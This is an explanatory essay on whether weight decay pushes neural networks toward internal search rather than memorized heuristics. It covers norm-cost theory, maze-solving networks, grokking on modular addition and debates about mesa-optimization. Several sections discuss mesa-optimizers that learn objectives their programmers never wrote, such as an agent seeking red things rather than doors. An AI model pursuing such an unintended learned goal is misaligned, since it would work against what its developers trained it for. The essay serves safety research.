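# Does weight decay favor general-purpose search over memorized heuristics?

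## What are weight decay, memorized heuristics and general-purpose search?

Weight decay is a technique for training neural networks. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training changes them step by step until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Weight decay also shrinks every parameter slightly toward zero at each step. Practitioners use it to stop weights from growing and to reduce overfitting, where a network fits its training examples closely but does badly on new ones. In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) trace the technique to a 1988 paper by Hanson and Pratt.

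Weight decay is a routine training setting that shrinks a network's weights, and small weights look like a kind of simplicity. A network can fit its examples by storing answers and rules of thumb, or by learning a compact procedure that works out each answer afresh. AI safety researchers ask whether weight decay favors the compact procedure, and whether that procedure tends to be an internal search for good answers. If both are true, weight decay would make networks more likely to end up running optimization processes of their own. The two claims need separate evidence, but it is easy to assume the second after accepting the first.

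### From a penalty on parameters to a preference among functions

Write θ for the list of all parameters and L(θ) for the data loss, a number that measures how badly the network fits its training examples. In its textbook form, weight decay replaces L with

J(θ) = L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖² is the squared norm, the sum of the squares of all the parameters, and the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Plain gradient descent moves the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers J fastest, and a learning rate α fixes how far. The gradient of the penalty term is simply λθ, so one step is

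θ ← θ − α(∇L(θ) + λθ) = (1 − αλ)θ − α∇L(θ).

The decay comes from the factor (1 − αλ), which is usually very close to one. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (Chou, 2025) used a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay constant of 0.1 for a baseline image classifier. At that learning rate, each step shrinks every weight by one ten-thousandth, so a weight that received no gradient from the data loss would lose about 63% of its size over ten thousand steps.

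Many networks train with Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's recent size. If the loss includes a weight penalty, Adam divides the penalty's gradient too, so weights with large gradients shrink less than the rest. Loshchilov and Hutter's decoupled version, AdamW, leaves the penalty out of the loss and shrinks every weight by the same fraction at each step.

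In either form, the penalty acts on parameters, whereas the question about stored answers and compact procedures concerns the function the network computes. Many parameter settings can compute the same function. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, illustrate this with a single ReLU neuron, which multiplies its input by a weight w, replaces any negative result with zero, and multiplies what is left by a second weight v. Doubling w and halving v doesn't change the output. The function that returns four times any positive input and zero otherwise can be computed with w = 4 and v = 1, for a squared norm of 17; with w = 400 and v = 0.01, for a squared norm above 160,000; or with w = v = 2, for a squared norm of 8. No setting has a smaller squared norm than 8, because v² + w² is never less than 2vw, which is 8 for this function. All of these settings have the same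 data loss, so only the penalty distinguishes them.

The norm cost of a function is the smallest parameter norm with which a given architecture can compute it. For the neuron above the cost, in squared form, is 8. Mathematicians call the same quantity the representation cost, and *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (2023) writes it as R(f), the minimum of ‖θ‖² over all settings θ that compute f, with an infinite value when no setting does. The useful fact is an identity. For any measure of fit C that depends only on the function,

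min over θ of [ C(f_θ) + λ‖θ‖² ] = min over f of [ C(f) + λR(f) ].

Minimizing the loss plus λ times a norm penalty is equivalent to first finding the parameters with the smallest penalty for each function, then choosing among functions. The penalty on parameters therefore becomes a preference among functions. If two functions fit the data equally well, weight decay favors the one with the smaller minimum penalty. A function with a larger minimum penalty is chosen only if it lowers the loss by more than λ times the difference. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) proves a version of this for networks with one hidden layer, showing that as λ goes to zero, the optimal parameters of the penalized problem approach the smallest-norm parameters among those that fit best. Even a very weak penalty therefore matters as a tie-breaker between functions that fit equally well.

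All this describes the best possible parameters, which a real training run may not reach because gradient descent moves locally and can stop elsewhere. Loshchilov and Hutter also prove that AdamW's decay is not equivalent to an ordinary squared-norm penalty for any choice of constant. In a simplified case where Adam's divisors stay fixed, they find that AdamW still minimizes a penalized loss, but the penalty gives more weight to parameters with large typical gradients. Training noise also affects the norm. Assuming that late updates are independent of the weights, Chou derives that the squared norm settles near γC/(2λ), where γ is the learning rate and C is the typical squared size of an update. The norm of a network in mid-training thus reflects its optimizer settings as well as the function it has learned. Norm cost indicates which solutions weight decay favors, but how far a particular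 run moves toward them is an empirical question.

### Four ways to solve a maze

Suppose a network receives a picture of a maze with the start and exit marked, and must return the route between them. Several quite different mechanisms inside the network could produce correct routes on the training mazes.

A network trained to solve mazes could hold a lookup table, which stores the answer to each training input separately. With a thousand training mazes, the table stores a thousand routes. It solves all of those mazes but can't solve new ones, and it must grow with every maze added to the training set.

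A network trained to solve mazes could store heuristics. A heuristic is a stored rule that gives a good answer on some class of inputs without comparing alternatives, such as "at a junction, turn toward the exit". Unlike a table of memorized solutions, such rules carry over to new mazes, but unevenly, because the corridor that points at the exit is sometimes a dead end. A network might learn many of these rules, each working where others fail. Some language models do something like this for basic arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found a sparse set of important neurons in several models that each implement a simple rule, for instance by activating when one of the numbers falls within a certain range. The unordered combination of these rules explained most of the models' accuracy. The paper concludes that the models use neither a robust algorithm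 nor memorized training data. Heuristics therefore fall somewhere between memorizing and generalizing, and an argument that only contrasts those two has no obvious place for them.

A third possibility is an exact algorithm that does not search. A classic example for mazes is dead-end filling, which walls up every cell, apart from the start and the exit, that has only one open neighbor. This can turn the neighbor into a new dead end, so the algorithm repeats the step until no dead ends are left. In a loop-free maze of any size, the cells still open are then exactly the route from start to exit. The algorithm never proposes a path or compares one path with another.

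Finally, the network could search. It could start at the entrance, extend a partial path into each open neighboring cell, drop the paths that hit dead ends or double back on themselves, measure the ones that reach the exit, and return the shortest. This is a small case of general-purpose search, a procedure that takes a problem or objective, generates candidate answers, evaluates them and returns a good one. It is general-purpose because the objective is an input. With a different scoring rule, the same procedure will find the route with the fewest turns instead of the fewest steps. Dead-end filling has no scoring rule to change, so in a maze with loops it leaves every route to the exit open and cannot choose among them.

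Writers on this subject use the word "search" in different senses, which explains some of their disagreements. The essay *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* uses it for a process that evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best one. The more candidates a process evaluates, the more search-like it is in this sense. The alignment researcher John Wentworth prefers a broader sense, in which search is any general problem-solving procedure that takes in a goal and returns a plan that meets it. The broader sense would seem to include Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves systems of linear equations directly, without trying out candidate answers. The definition above follows the narrower sense, which excludes both Gauss–Jordan elimination and dead-end filling.

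### Generalizing without searching

The third and fourth solutions, dead-end filling and path search, matter most here, and they are hard to tell apart from their outputs. On loop-free mazes they return the same route every time, and both handle mazes far from anything in the training set. An experimenter who sees a network fail on new mazes, adds weight decay, and then sees it succeed can reasonably conclude that weight decay favored a solution that generalizes, but the result is not evidence that it favored search over dead-end filling. The same caution applies to the best-known experiments on weight decay and generalization, which study grokking, where a network starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training data.

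*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) shows that the difference between heuristics and search is real. The paper tests a network that other researchers had trained on 9-by-9 mazes, all without loops and with the start in a dead end. The network applies the same block of weights repeatedly, so it can run for longer on harder problems. With 3,000 repetitions, it solved every test maze of the training type, 100 at each size, up to 99 by 99, which is about 120 times the area of the training mazes. This result might well suggest that the network had learned to search for paths.

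Knutson and colleagues then gave the network mazes with loops. Its accuracy collapsed, and it left the loops in its answers, just as dead-end filling would. Across 143,000 test mazes of various sizes and with varying numbers of loops, its output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time. But when the start cell had more than one open neighbor, its accuracy on loop-free 9-by-9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling solves those mazes. Retraining on data that included even a small fraction of looped mazes helped a great deal. The researchers suspect that the retrained models learned some other algorithm, but they could not identify it. The best available account of the original network is that it roughly carries out dead-end filling, which never compares paths.

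### Short to write, long to run

The claim that search is "simple" also needs unpacking, because at least two measures of simplicity are in play and they can disagree badly.

The description length of a solution is the number of bits needed to write it down. The minimum for a given function is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. If a route passes 50 junctions with two ways to turn at each, writing down the turns takes 50 bits. A lookup table of a thousand such routes takes 50,000 bits, plus the bits needed to identify each maze. A program that searches for paths might take a few thousand bits, and its length stays the same even for a million mazes. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) make the same contrast in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, where they argue that spelling out each turn through one long,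 complicated maze can take more description than a general method for finding paths through any maze.

Circuit size, by contrast, is the number of elementary logical operations in a Boolean circuit, which computes a function with a fixed arrangement of those operations. A circuit has no loops, so a procedure that repeats a step a million times needs a million copies of that step. The table's route needs only a small circuit, because there is little to do except read it out. A crude search that tried every sequence of 50 left or right turns would have to check about 10¹⁵ of them. A sensible search abandons dead ends early and does vastly less work, though still more than reading out a stored answer. An extreme example from the essay on inner search is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it happens to be in order. It is probably about the shortest sorting procedure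 anyone could write, but it is useless on all but very short lists.

Search tends to have a short description but require a large circuit. The weight norm, which weight decay penalizes, is a different measure from both description length and circuit size. Which of the two it resembles more depends partly on architecture, because a network that reuses the same weights at every step can repeat an operation without extra parameters, while an ordinary network needs new weights for each step.

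### Why the difference matters for safety

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through a space of possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is itself an optimizer in this sense. The training process that produced it is the base optimizer, the objective that the programmers chose for training is the base objective, and the objective inside the trained model is the mesa-objective. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it does not run a search, although a person optimized its design. For the same reason, a table of maze routes and a dead-end filler are not mesa-optimizers, however well they perform.

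The distinction matters to people who worry about learned objectives because a network that learns to search also learns a goal to search for, called a mesa-objective, which no programmer writes. For example, an agent trained in mazes where every door is red might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and its behavior would show the difference only when it met a blue door. If weight decay pushes networks toward search, then a very common training setting makes that kind of failure more likely. If it pushes them only toward algorithms that generalize, there is one less reason to worry.

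Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but they grant that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one. They also note that there is no general, precise definition of "optimizer", so it is hard to check whether a particular network is a mesa-optimizer.

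## Why would pressure toward simplicity produce search?

Hubinger and colleagues give two reasons why training might produce a model that searches. First, a model that meets many different situations may do better by working out what to do in each one than by relying on fixed responses. Second, a search procedure can be a short way of writing down long and complicated behavior. Only the second reason relies on a preference for simplicity, so it is the only one that involves weight decay. The first predicts search even in a network trained with no weight penalty, so an experimenter who found search in a network trained with weight decay would have to ask whether the varied training data had produced it instead.

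### Optimization during training and at run time

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits. Each bit cuts a set of possibilities in half, so picking one route out of 1,024 takes ten bits. They suppose that any given level of performance requires some minimum number of bits. Training can supply these bits by adjusting the parameters until the model's ready-made responses are good, or the model can supply them when it runs by comparing options in its current situation.

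Their model of this choice gives training a budget of P bits, roughly proportional to the number of training steps. The trained model will face N situations, each of which calls for a completely different policy (a rule for choosing actions). For a price of f(p) bits, training can produce a model that applies p bits of its own optimization in any situation it meets. The rest of the budget, P − f(p), goes into tuning ready-made responses. Because no response is useful in more than one situation, each situation gets only one Nth of that tuning. The model's own p bits need no such division, since it can spend all of them on whichever situation it is in. The total for each situation is therefore

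(P − f(p))/N + p.

Hubinger and colleagues assume that training settles on the p that makes this total largest, with f(p) no greater than P.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" leaves f(p), the number of bits needed to find search of strength p, unspecified. Suppose that f(p) = p², so that stronger search gets steadily harder to find, and that the total available, P, is 10,000 bits. With N situations to handle, each extra bit of search then takes away about 2p/N bits of tuning per situation, so adding search helps until p reaches N/2. Regardless of N, p cannot exceed 100, since 100² uses up all 10,000 bits.

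| Situations (N) | Best p | Tuning per situation | Total per situation | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With ten situations the best model does search, but its 5 bits are half a percent of the total, and a model without them would be almost as good. With a thousand situations p would rise to 500 if training could supply that much. Instead p stops at 100, which leaves nothing for tuning, but the model still applies ten times as much optimization to each situation as one that relies on ready-made responses.

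These results depend heavily on f. If finding even the weakest useful search takes 2,000 bits, so that f(p) = 2,000 + p², then search is no longer favored with ten situations and becomes worthwhile only at about 90. If that minimum is above 10,000 bits, search never appears, however varied the environment. A high minimum is quite plausible, because gradient descent moves by small improvements and can reach a search algorithm only along a path of models that mostly get better. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a large part of an optimization algorithm might have to be in place before performance improves at all. They don't estimate f, which would have to be measured.

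The model's prediction also depends heavily on the assumption that every situation needs a completely different policy, which rules out heuristics that carry over. If a thousand mazes fall into ten groups, and a single set of rules works for all the mazes in a group, then N is effectively 10 and the model predicts hardly any search. Hubinger and colleagues concede that N is vague, since one can divide an environment into situations at several levels. They also assume that a search of a given strength is equally hard to find however many situations there are, and they describe their model as a toy. How much the situations in real training data have in common is a second empirical question, and the answer surely differs between tasks.

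The examples in the paper fit this reading. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network doesn't need to search. Many machine learning systems in 2019 took vastly more computation to train than to run, and Hubinger and colleagues thought this generally favored a network of highly tuned heuristics. Go, chess and shogi were exceptions. The best programs for those games combined learned heuristics with a hand-written tree search, and the paper suggests that a network without that search would plausibly have to learn something like it to play chess well.

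### Search as a compressed policy

According to the compression argument, training generally favors less complex models, so if a task demands a very complicated policy, training will favor a compact representation of it. Search is one such representation, because the model stores a method for finding good actions instead of the actions themselves. A model that searches can also detect the important features of its surroundings at run time, so it has less to store about them.

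Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a single long maze. Suppose that storing its turns takes 10,000 bits and that a program for finding a path through any maze takes 3,000. If the pressure toward short descriptions is strong enough, training will produce the program, and the model will be able to solve every maze although it has only seen one. Variety can't explain this outcome, because with N = 1 the formula above puts the best p at half a bit.

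A maze-solving program can be short because the layout of the maze is part of the input. The route follows from the layout, so the program only has to compute it. When the correct outputs don't follow from the inputs, as when researchers train a classifier on random noise, compression is unlikely to help. Chess is closer to the maze because one general strategy works well across its enormous number of positions.

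The maze example doesn't show that the short procedure will be a search, because dead-end filling is also short. Determining which is simpler would require comparing their lengths, which the paper doesn't do. There may be tasks for which every short procedure involves search, but experiments are needed to find out whether the tasks people train networks on are like that.

Hubinger and colleagues identify three sources of the preference for simplicity. The first is an explicit penalty, which can come from parameter regularization, such as weight decay, or from architectural constraints, such as weight-sharing and sparse connections. The second is the architecture's own bias, since neural networks tend to fit simple functions even without regularization. The third is limited capacity, because a small model has to use its parameters efficiently to perform well. Weight decay is therefore only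 one of several possible causes of this preference, and the paper doesn't show that networks with smaller weights have shorter descriptions.

Hubinger and colleagues also describe an opposing pressure. Search takes time to run, so penalizing running time would favor working out good responses during training and storing them as heuristics. They hypothesize that penalizing description length favors mesa-optimizers while penalizing running time disfavors them, and they offer a similar, speculative conjecture about minimal Boolean circuits. Human evolution, their usual example of an optimizer that produced optimizers, was under strong pressure to compress because DNA specifies the structure of the brain only indirectly. Gradient descent has no such bottleneck because it sets every weight directly.

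### Regularization as the mechanism

*Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking*, a 2022 post by the pseudonymous writer orthonormal, builds on research into grokking and gives regularization a much larger role. In this account, a network memorizes first because it can build up stored answers one small change at a time, whereas a general method needs several parts that work together. Once there is little left to gain from memorizing, a small regularization penalty strengthens simple circuits that cover many cases, and these replace the stored answers.

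The post then imagines an agent that has memorized a complex optimal policy, and a circuit inside it that does some optimization of its own. At first the circuit agrees with the memorized policy in only a few situations. The network can still become simpler by handing those situations over to the circuit, provided that

complexity of the stored policy there > complexity of the circuit + complexity of specifying the situations.

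Suppose a network stores a table of a thousand maze routes at 50 bits each, a search circuit takes 3,000 bits, and a rule for recognizing the mazes the circuit gets right takes another 1,000. If the circuit gets 60 mazes right, it replaces 3,000 bits of stored routes with 4,000 bits of circuit and rule, so the network gains nothing by using it. If it gets 200 right, it replaces 10,000 bits and saves 6,000. A circuit that gets more mazes right replaces more of the table.

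This is a useful addition to the compression argument because it lets search replace a memorized policy piece by piece, which suits training that proceeds in small steps. It explains why a network would keep an optimizer circuit once it had one. It is much less clear how the network would build the circuit before the circuit saves anything, and the post assumes that such circuits will appear.

The inequality also applies to any compact circuit, whether or not it searches. In the post's first example, a network learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) using the discrete Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves. In the second, an imaginary network predicts the night sky, replacing stored histories first with epicycles and then with Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Neither the Fourier method nor Kepler's laws compares candidate answers, so neither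 network is an optimizer.

Complexity in the inequality would also have to mean something that weight decay penalizes. The relevant quantity is circuit efficiency, how large a score a circuit gives its answer for a given parameter norm. LawrenceC, a commenter on the post, doubted that the grokking research supplies a mechanism at all, because the experiments differ materially from how developers train large language models. He took the research as a hint that, more generally, simple solutions often exist but need many components to line up. In his view, both explicit penalties such as weight decay and tendencies built into gradient descent favor these solutions once there is enough data. If the built-in tendencies are strong enough, a network might find the same solutions without weight decay.

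### Search with heuristics inside it

John Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022) argues that many people who doubt that networks will learn to search mistakenly picture search as generating whole plans and throwing out the bad ones, which is very inefficient on large problems. A person planning a trip to the grocery store instead starts by noticing that her free time is the tightest constraint. She finds a gap in her calendar, then picks a store near wherever she will be, without ever considering most of the possible plans.

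Classic path-finding algorithms also avoid generating whole plans. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, the algorithm A* works out routes to places in between, such as Sacramento, and uses a heuristic, commonly the remaining straight-line distance, to decide which to extend first. Wentworth stresses that a general method, called relaxation, can produce heuristics like this one. It ignores some of the constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses that solution as a guide to the full problem. If one ignores the walls of a maze, for example, the shortest path is a straight line, and its length is a reasonable guide to which corridor to try. A system that can relax problems doesn't need to store a separate heuristic for each. The heuristics it does store can serve many goals. Straight-line distance, for example, helps with road trips between most pairs of cities.

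Search problems also break into smaller search problems, such as finding a path from Los Angeles to Sacramento as part of a longer route. A procedure that accepts any start and destination can call itself to solve these parts, and it is more compact than a collection of procedures with fixed goals. Wentworth concludes that pressure toward compactness favors search that takes its goal as an input, which is also the feature that makes learned search interesting for safety.

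This suggests that a network can both search and rely on heuristics. A compact network might store a search procedure together with the few heuristics that make it practical, and weight decay could then favor search while leaving many stored rules in place. Finding heuristics inside a network is therefore not evidence that it doesn't search.

Wentworth's argument for expecting compactness doesn't rely on weight decay, though. A policy that depends on fewer parameters leaves more of them free to vary without changing it, so it occupies a larger region of parameter space and training is more likely to land on it. If each parameter a policy depends on must lie within a particular tenth of its range, a policy that depends on 20 fewer parameters occupies 10²⁰ times the volume. If this argument is right, networks should lean toward compact policies even when λ is zero, and weight decay is at most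 an extra push. A commenter, Thane Ruthenis, added a reason closer to the variety argument: agents in the real world often face problems whose answers they could not have memorized, and where failure is fatal this creates a direct pressure toward generality. Wentworth agreed that his post had missed this point.

### The cost of running a search

Ivan Vendrov had published the opposite view shortly before, in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*. He thinks the compression argument is persuasive because of how people write software. Programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. The shortest program for a problem is usually some kind of search with a simple objective, but description length doesn't account for running time.

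Gradient descent works under a different constraint. The designer of a network fixes how much computation it does on each input, and training looks for the parameters that give the best results within that limit. Vendrov uses the example of a network that does 50 sequential steps of 100 million multiply-adds each, or 5 billion in total. If judging one candidate answer well takes 500 million, the network could judge ten candidates but would have no computation left for generating good ones. It could instead use all 5 billion to produce one good answer directly. Training doesn't penalize running time itself, but every operation used for search is unavailable for anything else. Vendrov suspects that the best-performing solution may often be a diffuse bundle of heuristics, or something people have no good intuitions about.

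Vendrov limits the claim to search in the narrow sense, so it doesn't rule out other kinds of goal-directed behavior. A thermostat steers a room toward a target temperature without considering alternatives, and gradient descent might well produce far more sophisticated systems of that kind. He also allows that search could prevail on tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as moving through randomly generated mazes, because there might be no more efficient method. Even mazes can have one, however, since the network that Knutson and colleagues tested roughly learned dead-end filling.

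In the first comment, the user tailcalled asked why the choice had to be between pure search and none, since a network might learn many heuristics about what usually works and use them to search far more efficiently. Vendrov agreed that search is a matter of degree, with depth-first search near one end and the thermostat near the other, but he kept his view of which end gradient descent prefers. He would not call a network very search-like if it made a rough guess and improved it with five steps of optimization, because nearly all of the solution would come from the guess. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since both expect networks to rely heavily on heuristics. They disagree about how much networks will also compare alternatives.

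One commenter thought that search is central to what humans can do, since nobody could build a steam engine with a bundle of heuristics unless a long process of trial and error had produced the heuristics first. Vendrov answered that humans owe their success more to language and imitation, which let them accumulate knowledge across generations. He gave the example of AlphaStar, a StarCraft-playing program that he said was superhuman in a complex domain and very likely didn't evaluate many possibilities before acting. The example is suggestive, but it rests on Vendrov's guess about how AlphaStar works, not on an examination of the network.

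### Premises that argument cannot settle

Wentworth's post changed Vendrov's mind about part of this. In a comment under it, Vendrov wrote that the existence of general methods for producing heuristics is a strong argument for expecting something like A* inside trained networks, despite the computation it requires. He accepted the argument from smaller searches only for networks that reuse the same weights, which ordinary transformers don't. He still rejected the compression argument, because gradient descent with weight decay finds policies with a low L2 norm, and a low norm is not the same as a short description.

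The debate over parameter volume shows how hard it is to replace that premise. Vladimir Nesov argued in the comments on Vendrov's post that behaviors with short descriptions fill more of parameter space. Vendrov replied with the example of a network that is just a square matrix of numbers, whose behavior in general has no shorter description than the matrix itself. Some matrices are simpler in the sense that they discard part of the input, but a randomly chosen matrix almost never does, so volume barely favors the simpler ones. Nesov's argument may still hold if one groups together behaviors that match only roughly, but then it depends on how one draws the groups.

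Vendrov also argued that if most parameters of a large language model were free to vary, it should be possible to compress the model to 10 to 100 times fewer parameters. He estimated that in 2022 the practical limit was about twofold compression before performance fell sharply. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a solution with half its directions free would already fill a very large region of parameter space. He added that the free directions might not line up with individual parameters, so one could not simply delete them. The compression figure is therefore weak evidence against the volume argument.

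It is an empirical question whether a network with a fixed budget does better by comparing candidates or by answering directly, and the answer may vary with the task and the size of the network. How hard a search is to find and how much situations overlap are also empirical questions, as is the more basic question of which algorithms networks learn. The 2022 essay *Searching for Search* expresses great uncertainty about what to expect and says it isn't even clear what "search" covers.

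Mathematics can, by contrast, settle part of the premise about norms. Bushnaq thought that L2 norm and Kolmogorov complexity might be nearly equivalent. His calculations suggested that the low-loss region around a solution is wider when the network uses fewer and smaller independent features, and he expected an L2 penalty to push in the same direction by discouraging the parts of a network from exchanging too much information. He wasn't sure that the resulting measure of complexity was Kolmogorov complexity. Vendrov replied that he would love to see the math, and that if L2 norm and Kolmogorov complexity exert roughly the same pressure, that was "definitely a crux" for him.

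## How does weight decay choose between memorizing and generalizing circuits?

Researchers can observe whether a norm penalty strengthens memorizing or generalizing circuits, whether or not a low norm amounts to a short description. They have done this most thoroughly on addition modulo 113, in which 100 + 50 gives 37. There are only 113², or 12,769, pairs of numbers, so an experimenter can train a network on some of them and test it on all the rest.

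A small transformer trained this way with weight decay typically groks. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) traced one such run in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. By step 200 the network answered every training pair correctly, but its loss on the test pairs had risen. That loss began to fall only around step 3,500, and the network generalized well by step 6,000. The puzzle is why the network keeps changing after step 200, when there are no training errors left to correct.

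### Logits per unit of norm

The network gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability. If the correct answer has logit z and all the others have logit zero, the loss is log(1 + 112e⁻ᶻ). The loss is 0.56 when z is 5, about 0.005 when z is 10, and about 0.0000002 when z is 20, although the network gives the same answer in all three cases. Varma and colleagues prove more generally that once a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying all its logits by any constant above one lowers the loss.

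Fitting the data keeps increasing the logits, and larger logits usually require larger parameters. Weight decay shrinks the parameters, and training settles where the two effects balance. The balance point depends on the circuit's efficiency, which is the logit it produces for a given parameter norm.

As an invented example, suppose a memorizing circuit needs a squared norm of 4 to produce a logit of 1, a generalizing circuit needs a squared norm of 1, and both squared norms grow with the square of the logit. With a weight decay constant of 0.005, a network that only memorizes has its lowest total loss (data loss plus weight decay penalty), 0.58, at a logit of about 6.6. A network that only generalizes has its lowest total loss, 0.20, at about 7.9. Both networks answer every training pair correctly, but gradient descent can still cut the total loss by two thirds by replacing the memorizing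 circuit with the generalizing one. This also raises test accuracy, even though the loss doesn't include the test pairs.

For test loss to fall late, the generalizing circuit must also be slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked that these conditions are enough with a simulation in which both circuits are fixed tables of answers. One table is right on the training and test inputs, the other is right only on the training inputs, and training adjusts only how strongly each contributes. When the generalizing table had half the norm of the other and a slow start, it began to grow significantly around step 2,500 and then took over, so test loss fell late. When it had twice the norm, it never grew. When neither table had a slower start, test loss fell together with training loss, so there was no grokking. Varma and colleagues set the norms by hand, so the simulation shows what follows if generalizing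 circuits are more efficient but is not evidence that they are.

### When the optimum keeps both circuits

How much each of two circuits contributes to the output depends on how fast a circuit's norm grows as it gets stronger. In a network with κ layers of ReLU units and no constant terms, multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the output by c^κ. Doubling all the parameters of a three-layer network makes its output eight times larger, so doubling the output takes only 26% more norm. Varma and colleagues apply this rule to circuits, so a circuit with norm P at standard strength has norm w^(1/κ)P when strengthened by a factor w. They allow κ to be any positive number.

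Let the generalizing circuit have strength w_g and the memorizing circuit strength w_m, and assume that at equal strength they produce the same logits on the training data. The data loss then depends only on the total, w_g + w_m. All that is left is to divide a fixed total so that the penalty is as small as possible. Leaving out a constant factor, the penalty is

w_g^(2/κ) P_g² + w_m^(2/κ) P_m².

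If κ is below 2, the exponent 2/κ is above 1, and each extra unit of strength costs more than the last. Even an inefficient circuit is cheap to run at low strength, so the optimum uses both. At the best division, shifting a little strength from one circuit to the other no longer changes the penalty, which means that

w_g^(2/κ − 1) P_g² = w_m^(2/κ − 1) P_m², or w_g / w_m = (P_m / P_g)^(2κ/(2 − κ)).

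If a memorizing circuit has twice the norm of the generalizing one, weight decay favors splitting the total 4 to 1 toward the generalizing circuit at κ = 1. At that value of κ, if putting the whole total on the generalizing circuit incurs a penalty of 1, putting it all on the memorizing circuit incurs 4, and the 80–20 split incurs 0.8. The ratio rises to 8 to 1 at κ = 1.2, the value in the simulation, and to 64 to 1 at κ = 1.5.

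At κ = 2, each additional unit of a circuit's strength adds the same weight decay penalty, and above 2, each unit adds less than the one before. Any mixture of circuits therefore has a higher penalty than putting all the strength in the more efficient one. At κ = 3, the 80–20 mixture has a penalty of 2.2 units, against 1 for the generalizing circuit alone, so the memorizing circuit drops to zero. Both results match a theorem that Varma and colleagues prove for any number of circuits. The theorem also covers other penalties, such as one on the sum of the parameters' absolute values, for which the dividing line is κ = 1.

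Training may not reach the best division of strength between the two circuits. In the κ = 3 example, if a network that only memorizes shifts strength to the generalizing circuit, its penalty rises by about half a percent over the first one or two percent of strength moved. The penalty drops below its starting value only after about 5% has moved. In this model, gradient descent could therefore get stuck with the memorizing circuit, even though it has the higher penalty.

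### Why memorizing gets more expensive

Varma and colleagues derive why the generalizing circuit should be more efficient from the size of the training set. Suppose one network is trained on D examples and another on the same examples plus one more. If the first network already answers the extra example correctly, the second needs no more norm to produce a given logit. If the first network gets it wrong, the second needs more norm to fit it. A generalizing circuit answers new examples correctly, so the norm it needs stays the same as the training set grows, while a memorizing circuit gets almost every new example wrong and needs more and more norm.

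The critical dataset size is the number of examples at which the two circuits are equally efficient. The table below uses invented numbers. When both circuits are measured at the same logits, each memorized example adds 2 to the memorizing circuit's squared norm, while the generalizing circuit's squared norm is 1,000 at any dataset size. The last three columns show the generalizing circuit's share of the total strength, calculated with the formula above.

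| Training examples | Squared norm, memorizing | Squared norm, generalizing | Share at κ = 1 | Share at κ = 1.5 | Share at κ of 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 1,000 | 17% | 1% | 0% |
| 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 33% | 11% | 0% |
| 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 50% | either circuit |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 67% | 89% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 91% | 99.9% | 100% |

The critical dataset size here is 500, and below it weight decay favors memorizing. If a task had only 400 possible inputs, memorizing would take a smaller parameter norm even if the network trained on all of them. Weight decay therefore favors whichever circuit produces large logits with a small parameter norm, rather than generalization as such. With enough data, that circuit tends to be one that applies a single rule to all the examples.

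The weight decay constant is not in the table because it multiplies the penalty on both circuits equally. Varma and colleagues therefore predict that the critical dataset size should not depend on the strength of weight decay, as long as it is above zero. The strength can still affect how long the switch takes.

### What the generalizing circuit computes

Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the method that a one-layer transformer uses for modular addition after it has grokked. As Varma and colleagues summarize it, the network treats each number as an angle. For a handful of whole numbers k, called key frequencies, it turns the input a into the sine and cosine of 2πka/113, and does the same for b. Its middle layers then multiply and add these values, using the identity

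cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the matching identity for the sine, to get the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b. Finally, the output layer gives each possible answer c a logit equal to the sum, over the key frequencies, of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

For 100 + 50 and the answer 37, a + b − c is 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns, every cosine is 1, and the logit is at its maximum. For the answer 38, the cosine is 0.998 at frequency k = 1, which hardly separates the two answers, but −0.61 at k = 40, which separates them easily. Adding up several frequencies leaves a clear gap between the right answer and all the others. Because 113 is prime, only the correct answer gets a cosine of 1 at any frequency, so the method is exact for all 12,769 pairs.

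The method is also compact, because it uses the same few sines and cosines for every sum. But like dead-end filling, it is not a search. The output layer scores all 113 possible answers, but so does the output layer of a network that has memorized its training set, and neither network generates candidates or tests them against a goal that someone could change. So in the best-understood case of weight decay replacing memorized answers with a general method, the general method is a formula.

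### Testing the account on real networks

To measure how much parameter norm memorizing requires, Varma and colleagues gave the training pairs random labels. No rule connects a random label to its input, so a network that fits the labels must have memorized them. For the generalizing circuit, they trained on large datasets and checked that the trigonometric pattern made up more than 95% of the size of the logits. They varied the dataset size, the weight decay and the random seed, and compared norms at matching logits. The norm needed for a given logit rose with the number of examples in the memorizing networks but stayed flat in the generalizing ones.

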